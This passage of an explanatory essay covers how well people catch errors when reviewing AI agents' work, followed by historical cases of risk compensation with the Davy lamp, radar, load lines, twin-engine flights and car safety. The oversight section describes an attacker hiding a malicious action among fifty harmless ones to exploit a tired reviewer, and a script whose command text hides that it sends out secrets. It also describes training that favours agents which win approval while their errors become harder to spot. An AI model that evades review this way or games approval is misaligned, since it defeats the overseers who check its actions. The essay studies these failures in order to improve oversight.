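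Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent about 11 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 6 on those where they didn't.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, but these extra checks often couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the mistake, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't expose it, and asking the agent to check its own code usually doesn't either. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't understand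 what it meant.

Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference to the catch rate. The average also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since the catch rate was 8% on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest.

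### Displays of an agent's steps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists every step it takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed the price of a youth ticket. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right figure.

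The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The list was the slowest to use, at about nine minutes for each wrong answer. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap.

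In the third study, the researchers built the list into the full record of the agent's steps. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. With the new display, they took 230 seconds instead of 271 to correctly reject a wrong answer, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

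The table shows what some of these catch rates would be worth to the claims firm, which pays $2 a review.

| Reviewers | Errors | Catch rate | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | Dangerous commands | 13.6% | $0.68 |
| Beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* | Silent defects in code | 17% | $0.83 |
| Advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* | Silent defects in code | 57% | $2.86 |
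| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, flowchart | Wrong answers from a web agent | 39% | $1.96 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, requirements list | Wrong answers from a web agent | 65% | $3.26 |

Insurance claims are neither code nor web searches, so the dollar figures only show how much depends on who reviews and what they see.

Real catch rates could be lower than those in the studies of code and web searches, because errors there were common. Four of the six programming tasks had a defect, whereas Anthropic hid one dangerous command among routine requests, which may explain part of the difference in results. People seem to relax quickly once an agent does well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. (The second figure comes from just six people.)

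They could also be higher. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that serious work would get more checking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that controlled studies of human oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, which leaves a gap between research and practice.

### Reviewers who tire

According to the developer site Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check stayed equally strict. Fatigue made the testers less effective, but it wasn't the main problem, since they would have let about 83% through even if they had stayed as alert as they were at the start.

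Evidence from real work points the same way but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for about seven months as they reviewed code written by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

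Yu and colleagues think reviewers got into the habit of approving agents' changes. But they couldn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and developers updated all four main agents during the period. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were just as attentive as before. The best evidence for habit is that approval depended more on how many agent changes a person had already reviewed than on the date. If better code were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But experienced reviewers may have learned, correctly, which changes need little checking.

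Reviewers may also check only part of an agent's work carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password and leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more out of habit, but a survey can't show whether that is the reason.

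*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives some idea of the consequences. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), researchers went through 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

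Asking reviewers to check more actions can make a system less safe if the reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches this result by modelling a reviewer, not by testing people. The modelled reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of requests, its capacity. After that, its catch rate drops by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

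An AI guard scores 125 actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25, sending all 125 lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending the riskiest 64% lets 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best choice is to send the riskiest 72%, which lets 22% through instead of 39%. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches it.

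As Turan says, the result follows from how the model assumes reviewers tire. Its assumptions about fresh reviewers are also optimistic. If reviewers miss most dangerous commands from the start, as Anthropic's testers did, sending them fewer requests will help only a little.

### What weak review does to a deployment

A firm that plans to use an agent with human backup has to assume how accurate the humans will be. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath and colleagues had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The systems were right between 66% and 76% of the time on their own. Each stated its confidence, and the study treated cases below a cutoff as if they had been sent to a person. No clinician reviewed them. The researchers assumed that the person would get 90% of these cases right,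 then repeated the calculation with other assumptions.

| Assumed success of the person | Average share of cases that need a person | Highest reliability target met with the agent still handling some cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53% | 85% or more |
| 95% | 45% | 85% or more |
| 100% | 39% | 85% or more |

Weak reviewers limit the reliability a firm can reach. Overall reliability is an average of the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's accuracy on the rest, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. When reviewers were 80% accurate, every case went to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and reliability target, so the agent was effectively unused.

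The 90% figure is demanding. If the agent is right on 60% of the doubtful cases it passes on, and the reviewer never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, the reviewer has to catch 75% of the agent's errors to get 90% of the cases right. A reviewer who catches 39%, like the average participant in *Looks Fine to Me*, gets about 76% right. Clinicians might do much better, but a hospital would have to measure that. The accuracy clinicians need also depends on the system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 would meet a 76% target if clinicians got 69% of its doubtful cases right, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would need them to get about 81% right.

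### When the person makes the result worse

Reviewers can also reject work that was right. With the flowchart, people in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study recognised 39% of the wrong answers but failed to accept 8% of the right ones. If every right answer that a reviewer turns down ends up wrong, review at those rates improves on the agent only while the agent is right less than about 82% of the time. Above that, there are so few errors to catch that the false alarms do more damage. (The 8% is one judgment out of 12, so the threshold is very rough.)

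People working with AI may often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that found this on average. The clinician in Huang and colleagues' data, who diagnosed slightly fewer cases correctly with AI than without it, fits that pattern. Some teams do better than either member would alone, so review can still help, but a firm can't assume that adding a person to an agent makes the work better.

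People are also poor judges of how well they work with AI. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, though they took 19% longer. Today's agents are much stronger than the tools in that study, so the slowdown may be gone, but there is less reason to think people have become better at judging their own performance.

### The irony of automation

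Reliable agents may also wear down the skills that reviewers need. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet has to handle the hardest situations. A more advanced system may therefore depend more on an operator who is less prepared. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars face the same difficulty.

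Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand over most of their work to an AI agent stop practising it, and then have to judge a long stream of actions that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They also describe a feedback loop in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and the reviewers are tired, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so the agent gets better at winning approval and its errors become harder to spot.

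Their evidence comes mostly from older automation and early studies of chatbots, and they present no measurements of agent reviewers losing skill over several years. The gap between skilled and unskilled reviewers does show how much such a loss could matter. If the catch rate of the bank's reviewers fell from 57% to the beginners' 17%, a $6 review would be worth buying only when the agent was wrong more than 7.2% of the time, up from 2.1%.

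One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that is still running. Still, there is some evidence of adaptation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' catch rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better and read the results more accurately. The improvement could come from ordinary practice with the tasks, and it happened within one session, so it is weak evidence of what years of working with agents will do.

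### Review that works better

Reviewers' catch rates are low partly because of what they get to see. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approval systems, not people, on commands from a coding agent. In one task, the agent ran a script whose name suggested a routine check, but the script read a file of secrets and tried to send it out, which the command's text did not reveal. When approvers judged commands by their text, 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks ended in harm, only slightly below the 19.7% with no approval. An approver that received a report of each command's effects cut this to 6.7%. In a separate test, it blocked 84% of the harmful commands and only 1% of their safe counterparts. A person who sees only a command's text lacks the same information, so a report of its effects should help people too, although they would still have to read it.

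Asking for review at better moments may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, and infers that they read the plans but approve the individual requests without reading them. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people often reject a plan after changing their minds about what they want. But plans come up rarely and each covers many actions, so it makes sense for reviewers to focus on them. The agent may not follow the plan, though, and experienced developers in Dhanorkar's study tended to assume that it would.

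Many developers would rather have agents that need less supervision. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that can be undone. A reliable undo reduces the harm from each missed error, even when the reviewer isn't paying attention.

To protect reviewers' skill and attention, Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work, and people may dislike systems that slow them down.

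Their most useful proposal for a firm is probably to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many of them reviewers find. Anthropic did much the same in its test. If reviewers find 40 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors like those is probably between 30% and 50%. That range rules out the 90% catch rate a deployment plan might assume, but it doesn't show whether the claims firm is above its 40% line. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may resent the surveillance.

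### Better oversight or faster oversight

Research on oversight can raise the catch rate or make each review cheaper, and the two have different effects on safety. Suppose the claims firm's reviewers catch only 20% of errors, so a $2 review is worth $1. Halving the cost of a review or doubling the catch rate would make review just break even, but 4% of claims would still go out wrong with the cheaper reviews, compared with 3% with the better ones. The firm has no reason to prefer either, so a funder who cares about claimants should favour work on the catch rate.

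A display that makes reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors could do harm, because a firm that believes its reviewers have improved may drop another safeguard. Grunde-McLaughlin's final display posed this risk. Researchers who test new tools for reviewers should measure the errors reviewers miss as well as their speed and satisfaction.

When review does improve, the firm can use the gain to reduce errors or to save money. If its agent gets 5% of claims wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 2% of claims go out wrong. If better tools raise the catch rate to 80%, the firm can keep the same agent and cut that figure to 1%, or switch to a cheaper agent that gets 10% of claims wrong and stay at 2%.

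## What miners, shipowners and airlines did with safer equipment

Owners of mines, ships and aircraft have also had to choose how to use a gain in safety. Their records go back far enough to show some of the results, though the oldest records are poor.

### The Davy lamp

Coal seams give off firedamp, which is mostly methane, and a miner's candle could set it alight. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. A society formed in response asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help in 1815 (James 2015, *Safety Underground*). Davy enclosed an oil flame in a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Firedamp can enter through the mesh and burn inside, but the metal draws so much heat from the burning gas that whatever escapes is too cool to ignite the gas outside. The engineer George Stephenson also developed a safety lamp in the same months.

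Until then, miners usually lit the most dangerous places with a steel mill, a wheel that a worker turned against a flint to throw off sparks. It was exhausting to use and could still cause an explosion. John Buddle, the leading colliery manager in the north-east of England, told the House of Lords that the Davy lamp cost five or six shillings and had replaced the mill completely (Buddle 1829, *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*).

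Owners used the lamp to reach coal they had given up. Miners in the region cut a grid of passages and left pillars of coal to hold up the roof. Removing the pillars later brought the roof down and left cavities where gas collected, so owners of gassy pits often abandoned the pillars. Galloway (1882), in *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain*, credits the lamp with making it possible to remove the pillars entirely and with the reopening of many collieries. Walker Colliery, for example, closed in 1811 and reopened in 1818.

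Miners also worked in worse air than before. According to Tate's *Further Notes on Safety Lamps* (1917), miners at some collieries used the lamps in gas until the gauze glowed red, and the owners employed boys to swap lamps that had become too hot to handle. Davy warned against keeping the gauze red-hot for too long, but he had also advertised the lamp as a way to make firedamp "useful to the miner" by burning it for light.

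The owners and their managers made these decisions, while the miners bore most of the danger. In 1835 the coal owner Nicholas Wood told a parliamentary committee that the coal pillars were valuable enough to the proprietor "to justify him in encountering the danger". *Work, Culture, and Protest in the North East Mining Community* (Colls, 1980) quotes him in its account of how the safety lamp led miners into the riskiest parts of the pit.

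### Deaths before and after the lamp

Grace's Guide, a reference site on industrial history, states flatly that the lamp increased accidents. The best-known evidence is the 1835 committee's count of 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it, a rise of 20%. Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) gives these figures without naming the counties, but historians generally take them to be Northumberland and Durham. The coalfield also grew in those years, and Colls and Buddle give rough figures for its workforce.

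| | Before the lamp | After the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 18 years | 447 | 538 |
| Deaths per year | 24.8 | 29.9 |
| People employed | about 11,500 (in 1800) | 21,000 (in 1829) |
| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 2.2 | 1.4 |

On these numbers, total deaths rose while the risk to each worker fell by about a third. The real fall was probably smaller, because employment was already growing before the lamp arrived. If employment grew steadily from 1800 to 1829, the rates in the middle of each period were about 1.8 and 1.5, a fall of about a sixth.

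Output is harder to adjust for. Colls puts it at about 4.5 million tons in 1801 and 10.5 million in 1851. Steady growth would mean about 36% more coal in the second period than in the first, and about a tenth fewer deaths per ton. But output grew fastest from 1826 to 1836, so the true fall in deaths per ton could be close to zero. James describes a much sharper change, with deaths per million tons rising steeply until 1815 and then falling just as steeply. An 18-year average would hide such a peak. Part of the drop might have happened without the lamp, since the years just before it were unusually bad.

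The count is unreliable, since the committee admitted it had failed to get accurate information and many counties sent no returns. A modern count quoted by the Pitt Rivers Museum finds 558 deaths from major incidents alone in Northumberland and Durham between 1786 and 1815, which is at least of the same order. Colls cites rates of five or six explosion deaths per 1,000 workers in many years before 1830, several times the rates in the table. Either those years were exceptional or the committee missed many deaths.

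Buddle thought the safety lamp had made explosions less likely, but he told the Lords in 1829 that the loss of life had stayed "nearly about the same". Boyd has him saying that it had grown, but that isn't in the transcript. Buddle attributed the continuing deaths to owners working far more dangerous mines that would not have existed without the lamp. This is risk compensation by the owners, but it doesn't account for all the growth in mining, because railways and rising demand for coal would have opened some new pits anyway.

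### Other explanations for the deaths

Some lamps failed because their gauze rusted in damp mines, and a strong current of gas could push the flame through the gauze. Davy showed this to Buddle and others soon after the invention. He had a jet of gas blown at a lamp until the gauze was red-hot and the flame shot across the room, singeing Buddle's coat. Davy told them to shield the lamp in such currents, but some mining engineers did not hear of the danger until 1835. That year's committee had every known lamp tested in a London laboratory, and all but one let an explosion through.

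It is unclear how many miners died this way. Buddle said that his collieries had used 1,000 to 1,500 lamps a day for twenty years without one causing an explosion. A newspaper report of August 1818, reprinted in Shropshire Caving and Mining Club's *North East England, 1818*, seems to contradict him. It blamed a Davy lamp for four deaths at Wallsend, a colliery Buddle managed. Two men and two boys had been working in an explosive mixture, and a boy fell while hurrying back with a relit lamp. The report called it the only explosion known to have started that way.

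Many miners kept using candles because the lamp was dim and they needed a flame for blasting with gunpowder. The lamp's poor light may also have killed people. In 1866 a trade journal argued that most accidents came from falls of the pit wall, which a miner was less likely to avoid in a "dim and uncertain light" (The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety*). Some explosions had little to do with lighting. The Spectator reported in 1843 that 34 people had died at Jarrow in 1826 after an eight-year-old child left a ventilation door open.

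The more damaging charge is that owners bought lamps instead of improving ventilation. An engineer told the 1835 committee that the lamp made owners take less trouble over ventilation. In 1843 a local committee at South Shields called reliance on the lamp a fatal error and demanded more shafts. Lamps were far cheaper than shafts. At six shillings each, 1,500 lamps cost £450. A Lancashire witness said he could sink a shaft for £1,000 to £1,500, and members of the 1835 committee replied that northern shafts cost £50,000. Colls thinks that figure was exceptional, but Buddle had known several shafts that cost over £30,000 including machinery.

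When an owner skips a shaft because he has bought lamps, the lamps crowd out his other safety work. But not every mine neglected ventilation. In 1813 Buddle considered roughly 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute enough for a mine, and by 1829 he thought one of his collieries needed 18,000.

Some evidence also suggests that pillar-working was not to blame. After an explosion at Haswell killed 95 people in 1844, a coal trade committee reviewed the eleven other great explosions of the previous fourteen years. It found that ten had happened where pillar-working hadn't started, and that the eleventh was doubtful. The committee had a motive to reach this conclusion, because it was resisting a costly proposal to pipe gas out of worked-out areas. If it was right, the safety lamp did its harm mainly by opening gassier seams, or did less harm than its critics thought.

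By the early 1850s the danger from explosions had clearly fallen. Colls gives 3.1 explosion deaths per 1,000 workers a year at 55 collieries in 1839–45, which includes Haswell, and 0.9 at all collieries in 1851–53. Other historians credit better engineering, but Colls doubts that ventilation had improved enough and points to changes in how owners and unions organised the work.

### Radar and speed in fog

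Merchant ships began to carry radar after the Second World War. It showed officers the distance and direction of other ships many miles away, even in fog or darkness. The rules at the time required a "moderate speed" in fog, which courts often took to mean slow enough to stop within half the distance the crew could see. Liner companies sold fast crossings on a timetable, and many captains with radar kept close to full speed in fog.

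Early radar displays showed where another ship lay relative to one's own moving ship, but not where it was heading. To work that out, an officer had to mark its position several times and draw a line through the marks. An officer who skipped this step could misjudge the other ship's course and turn into its path. Sailors called the result a radar-assisted collision, in which two ships detect each other in good time and then collide because of how one or both respond. In many such cases, the ships would have passed safely if neither had turned.

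The most famous example is the collision of two liners off Nantucket on the night of 25 July 1956. The Italian *Andrea Doria* was approaching New York in fog at nearly 22 knots, just below its full speed of 23. The Swedish *Stockholm* was heading the other way at about 18. Officers on each ship saw the other on radar. The Italian officers didn't plot the *Stockholm*'s movement, expected to pass right side to right side, and turned slightly left to leave more room. The Swedish officer plotted the *Andrea Doria*'s movement, expected to pass left side to left side, and turned right. The ships were closing at a nautical mile every 90 seconds, so the officers had very little time to react once they saw each other's lights. The collision killed 51 people and sank the *Andrea Doria*. The companies settled out of court, so no judge ruled on who was to blame.

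The sociologist Charles Perrow drew on this and similar collisions in *Normal Accidents* (1984), where he called shipping an "error-inducing" system. Owners press for speed and small crews, insurers spread the losses, captains have nearly unchecked authority, and no strong regulator oversees the industry. Perrow argued that companies in such a system use safety devices to go faster or to sail in worse conditions. He also thought that officers form a picture of the situation early and then read ambiguous signals to fit it, which a radar display makes easy.

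Perrow's account explains individual collisions well, but it is weaker evidence that radar made the sea more dangerous overall. The world's fleet grew quickly after the war, and nobody recorded the thousands of passages in fog that radar made safer. The *Andrea Doria* had also been going fast by the standards of the existing rule, so better enforcement might have prevented the collision without a new rule.

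Governments did write a new speed rule. The collision regulations of 1972, in force from 1977, require every ship to keep a safe speed at all times, one that lets it take effective action and stop in a suitable distance. Ships with radar have to take account of its limits, and the regulations warn officers not to rely on "scanty radar information". The *Andrea Doria* turned left in fog for a ship ahead, which the regulations tell officers to avoid.

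Whether a speed is safe is a matter of judgment, however, and courts usually examine it only after an accident. Separate lanes for ships going in opposite directions were easier to enforce. The International Maritime Organization reports 60 collisions in the Strait of Dover from 1956 to 1960 and 16 over a similar period twenty years later, after the lanes came into use. Radar had also improved by then and the safe-speed rule had taken effect, so the lanes can't explain the whole drop.

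### The load line

A heavily loaded ship sits lower in the water, so it has less buoyancy in reserve and takes more waves over its deck. In the nineteenth century, British owners could load their ships as deeply as they liked. Insurance might cover the ship and cargo, but the crew risked drowning, and courts could jail sailors who refused to go to sea. Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, campaigned against this in *Our Seamen* (1873), accusing some owners of profiting from ships that sank.

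An 1876 law required owners to paint a line on a ship's hull to show how deeply they would load it, but let them choose where to put the line. One Cardiff captain is said to have painted his on the funnel. Parliament did not make owners follow official tables, which set the line's position according to the ship's size and build, until 1890.

The fixed load line stopped owners from loading a safer ship more deeply. Suppose better pumps and a stronger hull cut the chance of sinking from 1% a voyage to 0.5%. Without a line, the owner might add cargo until the risk is back at 1%. If the line stays where it is, he can't, and most of the gain benefits the crew. He could still send the ship out in worse weather or keep it in service for longer. An inspector could check compliance from the quay before the ship left, which is not possible with a limit on speed in fog.

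Governments moved the limit as ships improved. Britain revised its tables in 1906 to let many ships load more deeply, and made foreign ships in British ports obey the rules too. A 1966 international agreement let large ships, and ships with strong steel hatch covers, sit lower in the water than before. Both times, shipowners took part of the benefit of better ships as extra cargo, but only after governments had agreed how much. It is uncertain how many lives the load line itself saved, because steamships were replacing sailing ships during the same decades.

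### Two engines over the ocean

From 1953, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. Piston engines failed often enough that flying far out over the Atlantic on the remaining one was too risky. Jet engines were far more reliable, and airlines wanted to cross oceans with two of them because two used less fuel and needed less maintenance than three or four.

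The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, let airlines fly farther from airports in steps. In 1985 it allowed suitable aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 up to 180. To qualify for 120 minutes, a combination of aircraft and engine type had to average no more than about 0.05 engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours. For 180 minutes, the limit was about 0.02. Airlines also had to meet extra standards for maintenance, backup power and fire suppression.

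A rough calculation shows how the FAA divided the gain between longer diversions and lower risk. On a ten-hour flight at the first standard, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down is about 1 in 1,000. The chance that the other fails during a two-hour diversion is about 1 in 10,000, so both happen on about one flight in 10 million. At the second standard, the chances are 1 in 2,500 and, over a three-hour diversion, about 1 in 17,000, so both happen on about one flight in 42 million. The permitted diversion became 50% longer, and the risk of losing both engines still fell by about three-quarters. The FAA could have allowed a diversion of more than twelve hours without raising that risk above its level at the first standard.

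The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, and they don't always. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because of a fuel leak. A wrongly fitted part on one engine had started the leak, and the crew fed fuel from the good side into it. They glided to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. Because engine failures can be linked, the rules for such flights cover maintenance as well as engine reliability, for example by discouraging the same mechanic from doing the same job on both engines.

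Flying became much safer over the same decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), estimate that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell about 39-fold, from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Passenger numbers rose about fourteenfold between 1970 and 2019, so the expected number of deaths fell by more than half. Most of the improvement came from other changes, such as better training and alarms that warn pilots they are about to hit the ground, but long flights on two engines did not prevent it.

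### Fewer people in the cockpit

Airlines also used better equipment to save on crew. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s might carry two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better radios and navigation systems replaced the navigator and radio operator, and automatic engine monitoring replaced the flight engineer. Pilots' unions fought the loss of the flight engineer, but in 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners, and two became the norm. Accident rates kept falling, so the smaller crews don't seem to have cancelled out the safety gain, although nobody can say how much safer a third person would have made those flights.

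Manufacturers then proposed to go further, with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research concluding that, with current cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. With nobody checking the pilot at the controls, a mistake may go unnoticed, and if he falls ill, the other might have to wake up and take over while still groggy. A pilot left alone can also crash the plane deliberately, as a Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015 when he locked out his captain and flew into a mountain, killing 150 people.

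EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change. Reliable autopilots and a good accident record were not enough, because the evidence for both came from flights with two pilots on duty.

### Why aviation kept more of the gain

It helped that airlines suffered for their own carelessness, since a crash kills the crew, costs the airline money and frightens off passengers. In the coal trade, the miners died and the owners often paid nothing. After Haswell, the inquest jury returned a verdict of accident, which, as James explains, freed the owners from compensating the families. But sharing the danger is not always enough to make people careful. The captain of the *Andrea Doria* was on the bridge himself, and he kept his speed because doing so had nearly always worked.

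Outside limits differed more clearly. The FAA made airlines meet a standard before they could fly farther from airports, and engine shutdowns are easy to count. The load line was just as easy to check. The 1835 committee proposed no law on mine safety, and government inspectors didn't begin going underground until after an act of 1850, about 35 years after the lamp was introduced. By then owners had long since used the added safety to mine more coal. The rule on speed in fog existed throughout, but it depended on each captain's judgment.

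The rewards for taking more risk also differed greatly between mining and aviation. The safety lamp made it possible to sell coal from pillars and abandoned pits that had been worthless, and there was always more coal further in. An airline gains from a longer diversion time only until its aircraft can fly the direct route. For most of the world's routes 180 minutes was enough, so longer times added little. But an airline would save money on every flight with one pilot fewer, and regulators still face pressure to allow smaller crews.

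## What drivers did with safer cars

The best measurements of risk compensation come from driving, although economists have argued about them for fifty years. Governments have counted road deaths every year for decades, whereas mine owners and shipping companies left patchy records. In one study, researchers also randomly assigned drivers better or worse brakes.

### Peltzman's forecast

In the 1960s the American government began to require safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. To estimate how many people would have died without these rules, the economist Sam Peltzman related death rates before the rules to income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then used that relationship to forecast deaths through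 1972 and compared the forecast with the actual deaths.

Peltzman wrote in 1975 that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found that the burden had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents that damaged only property had become more common.

According to Vrolix's (2006) review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Peltzman's explanation was that safer cars make fast or careless driving less dangerous for the driver, so drivers do more of it. Trammell's lone developer similarly builds a more capable system when safety knowledge grows. Pedestrians face the faster cars without the protection of a seat belt. Peltzman's theory left the size of the effect open, and his evidence on driving itself was weaker than his evidence on deaths.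 In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued only that the driving evidence was consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

The forecast is the weak point because it assumes the past trend would have continued without the rules. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that the American rate of road deaths fell by about 3% a year on average from 1920 to 2010. If the fall would have slowed to 1% a year without the rules, the rate after seven years would have been 93% of its old level, but a forecast that extends the 3% trend puts it at 81%. If the rules had brought the rate down to 81%, they would have prevented about 13% of deaths, but comparing the actual rate with the forecast would show no effect.

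Robertson (1977) disputed this result in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointing out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants from seat belts and the federal design standards. In 1984, Crandall and Graham repeated Peltzman's analysis with data up to 1981, adjusting for the weight of cars and for how much driving was on rural roads, on motorways and in lorries. They found some evidence of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

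### Wilde's constant risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk. A driver who feels less risk than his target speeds up or pays less attention until the risk he feels returns to that level. Offsetting is then complete in the long run, and a safety measure works only if it lowers the target, for example by rewarding drivers who haven't crashed.

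Supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at once, then returned to their previous level within about a year. Wilde interprets this as drivers feeling in danger, compensating with great care, and relaxing as they got used to the change. But people could be more careful while a rule is unfamiliar without having a fixed target level of risk, and the switch wasn't meant to make cars or roads safer.

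According to Vrolix, the main complaint is that Wilde did not explain how people set their target level of risk or how anyone could measure it. Without a measurement, the theory can fit almost any outcome. A death rate that falls 3% a year for ninety years ends up about 94% lower. Wilde could answer that Americans came to tolerate far less risk over that time, but he would have no independent evidence of it. Most researchers accept that drivers adapt to some safety measures, but not that they always adapt completely.

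### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. One analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that a driver with better brakes soon learns how quickly he can stop and leaves the same relative safety margin as before.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the idea on taxi drivers in Munich, as they describe in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They assigned drivers at random to taxis that were identical except that only some had antilock brakes, recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983, and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Drivers with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could be due to chance. They also drove faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes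 less well and got into more situations where somebody had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision.

Random assignment is the study's great strength, because careful drivers couldn't choose the safer cars. But one company's taxis have few accidents to compare. If each group had 100 accidents, a gap of 14 could arise by chance, so the study could easily miss a true benefit of 10%. Taxi drivers also earn more if they finish each trip sooner, so extra speed is probably worth more to them than to most motorists.

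Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. On the road between Oslo and its airport, taxis with antilock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for those without. At 80 kilometres an hour, those gaps are 49 and 62 metres. In a Canadian experiment on 81 people, those who had been able to feel the benefits of antilock brakes took a curve faster. But when NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, observed people on ordinary roads, those with antilock brakes didn't drive faster, accelerate harder or press the pedal harder than the others.

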